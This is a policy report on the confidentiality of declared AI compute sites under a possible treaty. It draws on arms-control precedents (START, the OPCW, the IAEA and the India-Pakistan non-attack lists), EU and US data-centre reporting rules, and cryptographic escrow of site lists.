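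But that reply fails if one side thinks it is about to lose for good. A government that expected a rival's superintelligence to leave it with nothing would see no value in waiting, and would prefer to strike even if it expected retaliation. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge this temptation, recalling that American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. They hope that a state will stop before it drives its rivals to that point, because it knows how they would react.

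According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a standoff based on sabotage would be stable only if each side could see clearly enough what the other was doing and had the means to sabotage it. American officials misread Iraq's obstruction of inspectors as a sign of hidden weapons, and a government could similarly misread a busy data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, partly so that nobody attacks a data centre that only runs consumer services. Supporters of their strategy therefore have a good reason to want sites declared, whether or not the sites are fortified.

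The draft treaty's complaint process is meant to slow a crisis down. A state accused of a violation has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and 5 days to explain itself. The council can then order an inspection, with access within 24 hours. In that time, a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents could do about 50 times as much training as the treaty allows in a single run. An accuser that believed this was happening might not wait, and the draft does not require it to in an emergency.

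The hardest objection to answer is that if the United States and China agreed to leave their data centres exposed to each other, the buildings would be exposed to everyone else as well. Iran, which had no agreement about AI with Amazon or the host countries, hit Amazon's data centres in the Gulf with drones. Supporters might answer that an understanding against deep bunkers could still allow guards, strong network security and defences against drones. These would help against weaker attackers, but the defences would have to stop a regional power's missiles while letting a superpower's through, and a government might doubt that its rival had kept to that limit.

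Some of the drafters' other ideas would avoid this problem. In their notes on withdrawal, they suggest that the United States and China could install switches inside each other's data centres, so that either could permanently shut down the other's chips, or that chips could need regular approval from several states to keep working. Hendrycks and colleagues also mention joint off-switches. An owner could then protect the building against missiles without losing its rival's trust, because the rival would have another way to stop the chips. Hackers would try to reach the switches, though, and the drafters expect secure controls on chips to take two to five years to develop.

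## How do existing treaties protect what states declare?

Both draft AI treaties cite as a precedent the classified exchange that accompanied START I, the 1991 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to cut their long-range nuclear weapons. Each government told the other where its missile silos and bases were, and both kept the list secret from everyone else. Some other agreements go further and forbid attacks on places that a state has declared or marked. States have used both methods for decades, but did not design them for buildings that companies own and rent out.

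### Coordinates for the rival only

The two governments put the coordinates and site diagrams in a separate agreement, signed in Moscow the same day as the treaty. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Related Agreements*, the United States did not normally classify such facts about its own bases. The Soviet Union wanted to keep the coordinates of its sensitive facilities from the public, so the two sides agreed not to release the document.

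The two sides limited the detail they gave even to each other. For silos in a group, each side gave positions only to the nearest minute of latitude and longitude, according to the Federation of American Scientists. A minute of latitude is about 1.85 kilometres, so rounding could misplace a silo by up to about 0.9 kilometres to the north or south. If inspectors could not tell two neighbouring facilities apart, their government could ask for more detail. The site diagrams revealed more because they had to be to scale and show the boundary, the road and rail entrances, and reference points with coordinates. Under the U.S. Department of State's *Notification Protocol*, each side also had to report changes in its data within five days.

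This secrecy did not protect a silo from the government most likely to attack it, because that government received the list. Both sides could accept this because satellites had already found the silos, and because each had missile submarines at sea whose positions it did not declare. Similarly, if Washington and Beijing exchanged classified lists of AI sites, they could keep the addresses from thieves, armed groups and third countries such as Iran, but each government would have to assume that the other's armed forces had its list.

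Rounding the coordinates would not hide a large campus, which satellite images show anyway. But it could hide a hall of 1,000 chips on an industrial estate, which might be one of several hundred buildings within an arcminute of the stated position. Inspectors would need the exact address, but governments not sending inspectors could make do with the rounded coordinates.

The successor treaty, New START, took effect in 2011 and capped each side at 1,550 deployed warheads. The two governments had to maintain a database of the locations, numbers and technical characteristics of their weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2017). The treaty text, reprinted in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), allowed either government to publish the total numbers of missiles, launchers, bombers and warheads. Each could publish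 data about its own weapons, but needed agreement in a joint commission to publish the other side's. Coordinates, site diagrams and the unique identifiers of individual weapons stayed secret unless both sides agreed to release them. Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *Where is the New START data* (2011), a post on a research blog, argued that the United States could therefore have published almost all of its own data, and that withholding the coordinates would do no harm.

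An AI register could divide information in nearly the same way. Governments could publish each country's total compute in H100-equivalents, so that outsiders could compare it with the limit. They would share addresses, floor plans and chip serial numbers only with each other.

New START also forbade concealment that would impede the other side's satellites and other national technical means. The ban did not apply to covers at missile bases or to shelters that protected weapons from the weather. An AI agreement would need a similar exception, at least for roofs, which hide a data centre's hardware from satellites. It could let owners hide the racks but forbid them to disguise the building as a warehouse.

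Russia suspended its participation in New START in February 2023. Moscow's condition for returning was that Washington work towards "general de-escalation", according to NTI's *Treaty between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, according to the encyclopedia article *New START*. The coordinates the two countries declared are still accurate, so an AI treaty would have to state how long its members must protect each other's lists after it ends.

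### One inspection at a chemical plant

The START treaties covered government-owned weapons. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) also inspects private factories, so the convention's secrecy rules are a closer model for AI sites. The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* sets out the basic rules, and a longer policy, which the OPCW (2017) revised after two decades of use, fills in the detail.

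The policy sorts confidential information into three levels by how much harm a leak would do. The AI equivalents in the last column are suggestions and do not come from any treaty.

| Level | Harm from a leak | Examples in the policy | Possible AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted | some | general reports on the results of inspections | a country's total computing capacity |
| Protected | substantial | inspection reports, plans for coming inspections | the address and chip inventory of one site |
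| Highly Protected | serious | site plans, customer lists, samples | floor plans, customers' names, activity logs |

A state chooses which of the three confidentiality levels applies to the information it supplies, including its annual declaration. But the convention has more than 190 member states, and it entitles all of them to see the declaration, even at the highest level. If an AI treaty copied this rule, the intelligence service of every member could read the full register.

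Suppose one government suspects a pesticide plant in another country of making nerve agent, and requests a challenge inspection. Before anyone travels, the OPCW must already have told the host government which inspectors it proposed to use. Each inspector has signed a secrecy agreement that covers their employment and the five years after it, and the annex forbids them to disclose what they learned even after they leave the job. The accusing government may want to send an observer, but the host can refuse. If the host accepts, the accuser becomes responsible for any secrets the observer learns and must have penalties in place for a breach.

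At the plant, the host points out the equipment, papers and areas that it considers sensitive and unrelated to chemical weapons. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's rules on managed access, it may then clear papers from desks, cover equipment, log off computers, and limit sample analysis to the chemicals that the convention controls. It may also ask the inspectors to choose some rooms at random instead of entering all of them. If it keeps them out of a room, it must make every reasonable effort to address their suspicion another way.

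The inspectors can ask only for information that their task requires. If they need the site plan and the customer list to trace a suspicious shipment, the host can keep both locked up at the plant and let the inspectors read them there, so that headquarters has no copy that could be stolen. An inspector who happens to see the recipe for a new pesticide is not allowed to write it down.

The inspectors' report may contain only facts relevant to compliance. If necessary, officials make it less sensitive before sending it to anyone besides the host. They store the information, as far as possible, in a form that does not directly identify the plant, and they show it only to colleagues who need it.

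If the plant's secrets later turn up with a competitor, the host government can complain, and the OPCW's director-general must promptly investigate. He can discipline staff who broke the rules and, in a serious case, waive their immunity so that a court can try them. A special commission considers disputes involving both a state and the OPCW. But the annex exempts the OPCW from liability for leaks by its staff. A company that lost a valuable secret might be able to sue only a former inspector, who could not cover the loss, so AI developers would probably want a compensation fund.

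This example is hypothetical because no state is known to have requested a challenge inspection. The OPCW has made thousands of routine visits to industrial plants, so companies have long experience with the ordinary secrecy rules, but nobody has used the rules for challenge inspections outside exercises.

Managed access would suit an AI agreement that only limited the number of chips. The host could cover screens and labels while inspectors counted the racks. Managed access would be much less useful for a limit on training, because the host could log off or cover the machines inspectors had come to check.

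### Nuclear design information

Under the IAEA's standard safeguards agreement, which dates from the early 1970s, a state must tell the agency each nuclear facility's location, purpose and capacity, the layout of important equipment, and the route that nuclear material takes through the building. The state must report this before any nuclear material arrives, and most states have since agreed to report as soon as they decide to build.

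The agency may not pass this information to other states or to the public. Only staff who need it for their work can see it. However, the agency can give its governing board, which represents 35 states, specific information about how a safeguards agreement is working. If a state considers a design particularly sensitive, it can keep the documents on its own premises and let the agency examine them there as needed. A state can also refuse individual inspectors.

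The option to keep documents in the declaring state would work for an AI site's floor plan, because inspectors need it mainly when they are in the building. It would work less well for an address or a chip total, which the overseer has to compare with satellite images and sales records at its own office.

### What happened when secrets got out

The OPCW had a public breach of confidentiality in 2019, when someone leaked an internal engineering assessment that questioned the organisation's findings about a chemical attack in the Syrian town of Douma. Further documents followed. Outside investigators appointed by the director-general concluded in February 2020 that two former inspectors had broken their duty of confidentiality, but the documents stayed on the internet. Because the documents concerned a dispute among the OPCW's own experts, the case is weak evidence of how well the organisation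 protects a factory's secrets.

Secrecy agreements and disciplinary rules do not protect against theft by outsiders. In April 2018 Dutch intelligence caught four Russian military intelligence officers beside the OPCW's headquarters in The Hague, with equipment in the boot of their car for intercepting the organisation's wireless network. The Netherlands expelled them.

In 2022 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Iran had obtained confidential IAEA documents in the mid-2000s and used them to prepare cover stories for the agency's inspectors. The report relied on intelligence officials and papers that Israel had taken from an archive in Tehran, and Israel had an interest in publicising them. If the report is right, the leak helped the state under inspection rather than an attacker. A cheating state that knew which building inspectors suspected could remove the evidence from it, so an AI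 inspectorate would have to protect its working papers as carefully as the declarations.

Neither these cases nor the CIA's use of inspection teams in Iraq involved a leaked declaration that led to an attack. This is limited reassurance, because a spy who copied a declaration would have no reason to reveal it. After a leak, the OPCW and the IAEA could punish staff or tighten their networks, but they could not make the information secret again. The most useful rule in either system is therefore probably the one that lets a host keep the most sensitive papers on its own premises.

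### The lists that India and Pakistan exchange

India and Pakistan exchange lists of their nuclear sites so that each side's armed forces know which places not to attack. After Israel destroyed the Osirak reactor in 1981, Pakistan feared that India would bomb its uranium enrichment plant, and a senior Pakistani scientist warned his Indian counterpart that Pakistan would strike nuclear facilities in Mumbai if it did. The two leaders promised in December 1985 not to attack each other's nuclear sites, and their governments signed an agreement on 31 December 1988.

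Under the *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement*, as published by the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, each country undertakes not to carry out, encourage or take part in any action aimed at destroying or damaging a nuclear installation in the other. Each must also tell the other the latitude and longitude of its installations on 1 January every year, and whenever there is a change. The ban covers "any nuclear installation or facility in the other country", so a site that its owner leaves off the list is still protected in law, although in practice pilots cannot deliberately avoid a site they don't know about.

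The India-Pakistan agreement does not provide for inspections. During negotiations, India resisted even a clause on regular contacts because it feared Pakistan would use it to introduce inspections. *Assessing the Efficacy of the India-Pakistan Agreement on Prohibition of Attack* (Mehmood, 2024) argues that each state may decide for itself which sites to list. The agreement's text does not clearly support this, since it refers to a state's "nuclear installations and facilities" and makes no exceptions. Still, neither government has publicly accused the other of providing an incomplete list.

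The only public lists date from 1999. They give positions in degrees and minutes, and for some sensitive sites they give the position of a nearby town. Mehmood calculates that a site could be anywhere within three to six kilometres of the stated point. A six-kilometre radius covers 113 square kilometres. An air force can keep a promise not to attack by avoiding the whole area, but an inspector would have to know which building to enter. A state could therefore give much vaguer locations for a promise of non-attack than for a limit on AI training.

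Both countries have long kept to the agreement. They first exchanged lists on 1 January 1992, and the Stanley Center's *Through the Sands of Time* (2024) notes that they continued even when other official channels had closed. Mehmood found no confirmed attack on a nuclear site by either side up to the end of 2024, a period that included a war at Kargil in 1999 and air strikes in 2019.

In May 2025 India and Pakistan fought for four days with aircraft, missiles and drones. India hit air and missile bases that probably had nuclear-related roles, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, quoted in Pakistan Telegraph's *With approx 190 warheads, India widens nuke arsenal lead over Pakistan* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *Ceasefire Halts India, Pakistan Missile Exchange* describes an alleged strike on the Nur Khan air base, near the headquarters of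 the body that oversees Pakistan's nuclear forces. Social media users claimed that India had also hit nuclear installations in the Kirana Hills. An Indian air marshal denied it, and the IAEA said no Pakistani facility had leaked radiation, according to The Week's *No radiation leak from any nuclear facility in Pakistan* (2025).

The IAEA's statement does not settle the question, because a bomb can block a tunnel without releasing any radiation. Outsiders also cannot check whether any of the bases were on Pakistan's list. The agreement covers places that hold nuclear material, so an air base or a headquarters might fall outside it even if it was very important to Pakistan's nuclear forces. Despite the fighting, officials exchanged the lists again on 1 January 2026, according to Pakistan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Annual Exchange of Lists of Nuclear Installations and Facilities* (2026).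 It was the 35th consecutive exchange, according to News On AIR's *India, Pakistan exchange list of nuclear installations under agreement* (2026).

It is harder to tell whether the agreement prevented any attacks. Mehmood discusses an objection by Toby Dalton, an American specialist on nuclear policy, that the annual exchange is largely symbolic and that nuclear deterrence is what prevents attacks. Mehmood replies that the agreement also guards against accidental strikes, because planners can enter the coordinates as places that their weapons must not hit. Military plans are secret, so he has to presume that planners use the lists this way. He also thinks the agreement let both sides relax the air defences around their nuclear sites. But each country could bomb the other's reactors in retaliation with or without an agreement, so the long record of restraint doesn't show how much the agreement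 contributed beyond the threat of retaliation.

A similar promise about AI sites would be most credible between the United States and China, because each could retaliate. But the Indian and Pakistani agreement protects installations "in the other country", so a US-China version with the same wording would not cover an American company's data centre in the Emirates. The agreement also does not mention hacking, so Mehmood proposes a separate ban on cyberattacks. This omission would matter even more for AI sites, because a thief could copy model weights without damaging anything.

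India proposed extending the agreement to cities and economic targets in 1994 and 1998, and Pakistan declined both times. Pakistan had weaker conventional forces and relied on threatening such targets to deter an invasion. The same difficulty would arise with AI, because a government that wanted to be able to disable a rival's data centres, as Hendrycks and colleagues recommend, could not also promise to spare them. One option would be to protect a site only while inspectors could confirm that it was obeying the agreement, though the owner would then worry about a hostile or mistaken report.

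### Dams, dykes and nuclear power stations

The law of war gives special protection to a few kinds of structure. Article 56 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, covers dams, dykes and nuclear power stations. An armed force may not attack them, even if they are military objectives, when the attack could release water or radiation and cause severe losses among civilians. Article 56 is therefore broader than Mehmood suggests in writing that the law protects only reactors with little or no military value.

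A nuclear power station loses this protection only if it supplies electricity in "regular, significant and direct support of military operations" and an attack is the only feasible way to stop that support. A dam or dyke loses it only if it is also being used for something other than its normal function. Even then, the ordinary rules that protect civilians apply.

A state may mark these structures with three bright orange circles in a row so that pilots can recognise them, but unmarked structures have the same protection. The owner of a structure may also place weapons there if they can only repel an attack on it.

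A data centre cannot itself qualify, whether or not it serves armed forces, because the article covers only the sites it lists, and destroying a data centre releases nothing comparable to a flood. It has only the general protection of civilian objects, which it could easily lose if it processed drone video for an army. Other military targets close to a dam or nuclear power station share its protection if hitting them could cause the same disaster, so a data centre beside a reactor might benefit. But under the article, states should also avoid putting military targets in such places, and an owner who chose the spot for its protection would be using the people living nearby as a shield.

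Governments could agree on a new sign for data centres, but it would be hard to trust. A dam's main function is visible and seldom changes, whereas a data centre can quickly take on a military customer without any change to the building. A better starting point is the 1999 protocol on cultural property, under which a state can get enhanced protection for an important monument if it declares that nobody will use the site for military purposes. A state could make a similar declaration about a data centre that only trained commercial models. Inspectors would have to check the data centre from time to time, and many owners would have to give up military contracts.

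The legal protection of power stations has also failed in practice. Russia is a party to the protocol, but its forces attacked and occupied the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power station in Ukraine in March 2022, even though they knew what it was. The United States, India, Pakistan, Israel and Iran have never ratified the protocol. Marking a site with a sign can help attackers who want to obey the law avoid it, but it also makes the site easier for other attackers to see.

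India and Pakistan's agreement protects civilian and military nuclear sites alike, so the two countries don't have to argue about whether a site has a military use. The same rule would suit data centres that do both civilian and military work. But India and Pakistan give up little in a short war by sparing each other's reactors. Sparing a data centre that helped the enemy choose targets would be a much greater military disadvantage, so states might keep such a promise in peacetime and abandon it once fighting began.

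### Private owners and changing hardware

Under START I, governments could declare silos they had built themselves. An AI register would depend on companies, so each state would first need a law requiring them to report and an office to collect the reports. The Chemical Weapons Convention already works this way. This arrangement adds another place from which the list can leak, and the international body's secrecy rules would be of little use if a thief could get the same file from a national ministry. The convention therefore also requires its members to protect the information they receive according to its level of confidentiality, and to explain on request how they do so.

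A chemical company can decide which of its own secrets to show an inspector, but a cloud company also holds the secrets of thousands of customers, who may be in other countries and may not know about the treaty. The OPCW already treats customer lists as highly sensitive, and an inspectorate for compute sites could easily do the same. Operators could also give inspectors code numbers in place of customers' names, and reveal a name only if the work under that number looked suspicious.

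The START reporting rules would need more adjustment. New START capped each side at 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and officials could track each one by its identifier. A single AI campus may hold 100,000 chips. If 5% of them failed in a year, the owner would replace about 14 a day, and a rule requiring notice of each change within five days would produce a constant stream of reports from one site. A state could instead report only when a site's capacity changed by more than, say, 2%, and keep the serial numbers at the site for inspectors to sample.

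New START also let inspectors return to facilities that a state had removed from its list, to confirm that the state was not using them for banned purposes. A similar rule would be valuable for AI, because an empty data centre keeps its power supply and cooling plant, and its owner could fill it with chips again within months.

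## What must operators already tell governments and the public?

Companies already report some of the information that an international register of AI sites would need. Legislators wrote most of the laws requiring these reports with electricity and water in mind, but they still had to decide which facts about a data centre only officials may see. That decision is now in dispute in the European Union.

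### What the European Union collects

The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023 set up a database of data centres, and the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) lists what goes into it. Operators must report on any site whose computing equipment could draw at least 500 kilowatts, enough to run roughly 420 H100-equivalents, not counting cooling.

By 15 May each year, the operator reports on the previous calendar year. It gives the site's name, owner and municipality, but not its street address. It also reports floor area, power demand, electricity and water use, waste heat, data traffic, and how much spare power and cooling equipment the site has. It does not have to report how many AI chips the site holds, who uses them or what they run. The measure of server capacity comes from a general performance benchmark. An AI inspector could use the database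 as a list of buildings to visit, but would still have to count the chips.

The Commission sees all the reports, and each national government sees those for its own territory. The public sees totals and averages for each country and for the EU, including the number of sites in each size class. The top class starts at 10 megawatts, so the published counts group a large company's office data centre with a gigawatt AI campus.

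The regulation lets the Commission publish average efficiency for a size class only if the class contains at least three sites, to stop readers from working out a single site's figure from the average. This rule does not apply to the national totals for electricity and water. If a country had only two reporting sites, either operator could subtract its own figures from the totals and learn the other's.

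### The dispute over the secrecy clause

The directive requires governments to make operators publish information about each site, except trade secrets and other information protected by law. The regulation, however, requires the Commission and national governments to keep each site's figures confidential. EUDCA, the European data centre industry's association, advises its members that public access therefore depends on how each country has put the directive into national law.

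In practice the public often sees little. The Netherlands had 186 data centres above the threshold in late 2025, but only 44 published their electricity use and 47 their water use, according to TechRadar's *Most data centers are still refusing to say how much water*. Journalists at Lighthouse Reports, who requested the data in all 27 EU countries, considered the Netherlands one of the more open countries.

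The secrecy clause came from the industry. AlgorithmWatch's *Copy, paste, govern* compares Microsoft's proposed wording with the adopted text, and the two are nearly identical. The clause's origin does not make it wrong, and operators had some practical concerns. DIGITALEUROPE (2024), a trade association for technology companies, asked whether customers who install their own servers in a shared building could pass data to the building's operator, and how anyone would keep confidential data secure.

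But the clause justifies secrecy by the "commercial interests of operators and owners" and does not mention attacks. It gives the same protection to information about a site's water use and its spare power equipment. A saboteur would learn almost nothing from the water use, but could learn from the equipment whether cutting one power line would stop the chips or whether a second line would take over.

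*How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* reports that ten legal scholars told Investigate Europe the clause could violate EU transparency rules, especially the Aarhus Convention, a treaty that gives the public a right to environmental information. One critic, Kristina Irion of the University of Amsterdam, wants officials to decide case by case what deserves commercial protection, according to the Irish Examiner's *US tech firms successfully lobbied EU to hide environmental toll*. The convention would allow this, since it treats public security and commercial confidentiality as separate grounds for refusing a request. An authority could withhold details of backup power on security grounds and still release water figures.

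In September 2026 Lighthouse Reports took the dispute to the committee that reviews compliance with the Aarhus Convention. Lighthouse Reports' *Why we made a legal filing to the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee* (2026) also criticises the rating scheme that the Commission proposed on 21 September. The scheme would give each reporting site a label grading its energy and water efficiency from A to G. The first labels are due from 15 August 2027, according to Legal 500's *Data Centre Energy Efficiency* (2026).

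Efficiency grades show neighbours little about the burden a site puts on their grid. The energy grade compares a site's total energy use with the energy its computers use. A site with 100 megawatts of computers and a site with 1 megawatt would get the same grade if each needed a fifth more for cooling and other overheads, although the first uses a hundred times as much electricity. A public label would also confirm that a site exists. For a small AI site in an ordinary building, that could help an attacker more than publishing its water bill would.

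The scheme exempts sites that serve only defence or civil protection, whereas the draft AI treaties would put military clusters on the register. On 10 November, Nicolás González Casares, a member of the European Parliament, called for consumption figures for each site, according to Miljö & Utveckling's *EU-parlamentariker ifrågasätter datacentersekretess*. Parliament and the national governments can reject the scheme but cannot amend it. Their two-month review was due to end in late November, but they could extend it by two months.

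### Questions about security

In August 2026 the Commission asked AI developers to describe their security practices. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect both the models and the physical infrastructure behind them, so here a regulator has a reason to ask about guards and network defences. Officials must keep the information they obtain under the Act confidential. A full answer would be far more useful to a thief than anything in the energy database, so it matters how much detail the Commission asks for and how long it keeps the files.

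An audit can reduce the number of copies of a company's security plans. Illinois's SB 315 places audit duties on AI developers. As in a chemical inspection, the auditor could read the plans on the company's premises and give the state only the findings. The state would then have to trust an auditor whom the company may be paying.

### A US reporting rule that never took effect

The United States came close to requiring the kind of declaration that an AI agreement would need. In October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which required the Commerce Department to make companies report the existence, location and total computing power of their largest clusters. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security set out the details in a proposed rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024).

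A proposed BIS rule would have required companies to report every quarter on clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations a second, and on their plans for the next six months, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Proposes Reporting Requirements for Large AI Models and Computing Clusters*. That threshold is about 100,000 H100s at peak speed, far above the draft treaties' limit. Sites of that size are hard to hide, so reporting their addresses would have added little risk. The six-month plans were more sensitive because chip orders don't show up in satellite images.

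President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, and the bureau does not appear to have issued a final rule. The proposal also relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government survey industries important to defence. A future rule could rely on it too. The Act restricts the release of answers that a company asks the government to keep confidential.

Another American law, the Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002, lets companies give the Department of Homeland Security information about weaknesses in critical infrastructure. If the department accepts the information for protection, neither federal nor state open-records laws can force its release. An official who knowingly discloses it unlawfully can go to prison for up to a year. But the Act covers only voluntary submissions of facts that are not normally public, so it would not protect the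 address of a well-known campus, and a compulsory AI register would need its own secrecy clause.

Britain designated data centres as critical national infrastructure in September 2024. The status gives operators more government help with threats and emergencies, but it did not by itself require them to report anything. As introduced in November 2025, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would make operators register with a regulator and report serious incidents within 24 hours. It would cover sites of 1 megawatt or more, or 10 megawatts or more if a company uses the site only for itself. A developer training its own models on 8,000 H100-equivalents in its own building could therefore fall outside the bill.

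### Code names and confidentiality agreements

Much of the secrecy that neighbours encounter comes from contracts. A company planning a data centre may buy the land through a subsidiary with an uninformative name, give the project a code name, and ask local officials to sign a confidentiality agreement before telling them who the buyer is.

Project Blue brought this arrangement to Tucson, Arizona, in 2025. County staff had signed a confidentiality agreement and would not name the company planning to use the site. Reporters at Arizona Luminaria then found a county memo that named Amazon Web Services. In August the city council voted unanimously against the project after weeks of protest about its demand for water and power.

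Companies have reasonable arguments for keeping a land purchase secret. Landowners may raise their prices if they know that one of the world's richest companies is buying. Rivals could learn where the company plans to expand and compete for the same power supply. The company may also be comparing several towns, most of which it will reject. Local officials sometimes accept secrecy because they fear the investment will otherwise go elsewhere.

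Residents have to live with the decision but may get only a few weeks to comment on it. They want to know whether the grid and water supply can cope, what will happen to the land, how noisy the site will be and what tax breaks the company will receive. These worries will probably grow in Europe. EU data centres used about 68 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024 and may use 114 by 2030, according to Eunews' *The EU has set out a plan to limit the environmental impact* (2026), and the EU wants to triple their capacity. The European Parliament's lead negotiators on a new cloud computing law want officials to inform local communities before choosing zones for data centres, according to Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026).

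Companies usually drop a data centre's code name once they have the land and the permits, even though the site can be attacked for as long as it stands. This timing suggests that the secrecy mostly keeps the land price down and spares the project some opposition.

A data centre's water use can be both a commercial secret and a political issue. In 2021 The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, refused to tell The Oregonian how much water Google's data centres used, arguing that the figure was a trade secret, and sued the newspaper to avoid releasing it. The city gave in after 13 months, and the records showed that Google used more than a quarter of the city's water. Residents learned how much of their water Google was using, and the figures were of little use to an attacker because anyone could already see where the buildings were.

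The table applies the same reasoning to four facts about a large site.

| Fact | Why neighbours want it | What an attacker gains | What secrecy mainly protects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer's name before the land sale | to judge the company's record and any tax breaks | almost nothing, since there is no building yet | the buyer's bargaining position |
| Yearly electricity and water use | to plan local supplies | a rough ranking of sites | commercial and political interests |
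| Tenants' names | to learn whether they live beside a military target | a reason to choose this building | customers' privacy and the site |
| Spare power and cooling equipment | to judge noise and fumes from generators | how much must fail before the chips stop | the site |

Whether to disclose tenants' names is the hardest question. Iran may have needed to know that Amazon was a tenant before it attacked the Bahraini telecoms building at Askar, so hiding a tenant's name can protect a site. But neighbours are also in danger if an army rents space there, and they have a stronger claim to know than a distant competitor does. Operators could tell neighbours whether the site is used for military work without naming its customers, although attackers might want that information too.

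### Files that anyone can read but nobody can copy

The United States lets the public read sensitive files about chemical plants but does not publish them. Companies that hold large amounts of dangerous chemicals must send the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) a risk management plan, which includes an estimate of how far a toxic cloud or an explosion could reach in a worst-case accident. Neighbours can use that estimate to press for safer equipment, but a terrorist with a searchable national collection of estimates could find the plant where an attack would do the most harm.

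The EPA had intended to put the plans online, but the FBI objected. The U.S. Congress' *Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act* (1999) restricted access to the accident scenarios while the government weighed the risks and wrote permanent rules. Those rules, reproduced in eCFR's *Distribution of Off-Site Consequence Analysis Information* (2000), were still in force in August 2026.

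The government must provide at least 50 reading rooms around the country. Visitors can read paper files on up to ten plants a month, located anywhere in the country, but cannot take the files away or copy them by machine. They must first show official photo identification, sign in, and certify that they have not exceeded the monthly limit.

Local people get wider access. Someone who shows that they live or work in a district can read the file for every plant there, and for any plant outside it whose worst accident could reach the district. These files do not count towards the ten. Local emergency planning committees may also show them to visitors without checking identification or keeping records. People who don't want to travel can enter an address on an EPA website to learn whether an accident might reach it.

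Federal, state and local officials can get the files electronically for their work, but they face criminal penalties if they release the files to the public outside these rules or release a ranking of named plants drawn from them.

The monthly limit mainly prevents someone from collecting all the plans. About 12,000 plants file them, so one person reading ten a month would need a century to read them all, and a hundred people would need a year. The limit does little against an attacker who has already chosen a plant, who can read its file on the first visit but would leave a signature. A foreign intelligence service could send several people with false papers.

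The government could let people read about AI sites in the same way. Residents could read the electricity, water and generator records for a data centre that shares their grid or water supply, while people from elsewhere could read only a few files a month. Staff would have to collect phones at the door, because a visitor can now photograph a file in seconds.

A limit of ten files a month would be far too loose to protect the largest AI sites, because one person could read about all 96 data centres on Epoch AI's map within ten months, and the map is already public. The limit would give more protection to a long register of smaller sites. Reading rooms would probably be most useful for sites with a few thousand chips, which can strain a local substation and may still be unknown to most attackers. Neighbours have little use for a file on two servers in an office.

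## Can a site be checked without revealing more than the check needs?

Even with reading rooms and secrecy rules, somebody still holds a complete file, which a thief can copy or a dishonest official can pass on. Researchers have proposed two ways to limit the information the overseer holds. A state can seal its list of sites and open it one entry at a time, or devices inside a site can report whether the owner is complying without passing on the data they examined. Both aim for what Daley calls filterability, the separation of evidence about compliance from everything else a site contains.

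### A sealed list

In *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification*, Philippe, Glaser and Felten (2018) designed the sealed list for nuclear talks with North Korea. The United States wanted a complete declaration of weapons sites at the start, but North Korea feared it would serve as a target list if the talks collapsed. Under the proposal, North Korea's diplomats could bring a cryptographic commitment to the whole list, a single 256-bit code that would fit on one line of paper.

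The code comes from a hash function, a procedure that turns any text into a short code of fixed length. Anyone with the text can compute its code, but there is no known practical way to recover an unknown text from its code or to find two texts with the same code.

Philippe and his co-authors use a tree of codes so that a state can reveal one site without revealing the others. If the state hashed its whole list together, it would later have to reveal everything or nothing. With four sites, the state hashes each entry into its own code, hashes the codes of sites 1 and 2 together and those of sites 3 and 4 together, then hashes the two results into one top code. It gives its rival only the top code. To reveal site 4 later, it hands over that entry, the code of site 3 and the joint code of sites 1 and 2. The rival recomputes the top code and compares it with the one it first received. A match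 shows that the entry was on the original list, without revealing anything about the other three sites.

Each entry can also have layers. For an AI site, the outer layer might hold the address and the type of building, and the inner layer the number of chips and their serial numbers. The state could open the outer layer when an inspection was due and the inner one when the inspectors arrived. The sealed serial numbers could expose chips counted twice only if the state agreed not to move chips between sealed sites in the meantime, or agreed to report each move.

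Suppose a state lists 40 AI sites in escrow and opens ten entries in the first year. If the agreement then breaks down, its rival has ten addresses instead of 40. The state would probably have started with large campuses that the rival could already see from orbit. But opened entries can't be closed again, so once the state has opened all 40, the rival has the same list an ordinary declaration would have given it. The escrow therefore delays disclosure but does not prevent it. The delay is most useful for sites of a few thousand chips, which the rival may not have found.

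### Why each entry needs a random value

A hash function hides a text only if nobody can guess the text. The United States covers about 9.8 million square kilometres, or 980 million squares 100 metres on a side. If a state of that size hashed only the coordinates of each site, a rival with the hashes could hash every square in the country and look for matches. A computer checking a million squares a second would finish in about 16 minutes.

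The state therefore adds a long random number to each entry before hashing it. With 256 random bits, there are about 10^77 possibilities for every square, far too many to try. When the state opens an entry, it also reveals the random number so that the rival can check the code. Philippe and his co-authors add a second random number, supplied by the other side, which proves that the state prepared the entry only after receiving that number.

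Their full design covers North Korea with a grid of 151,200 points, one minute of latitude and longitude apart. They expect only 100 to 200 real sites, but the state makes an entry for every point, including those where it has nothing to declare. A map of the United States in 100-metre squares would need a tree with 30 levels, but the proof for any one square would still be less than a kilobyte.

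Random numbers matter even more in this version because each place in the tree corresponds to a known square. Opening one entry means handing over its neighbour's code, and without random numbers a single guess, "no site here", could show the rival that the neighbour was empty. The rival could recognise whole empty districts in the same way.

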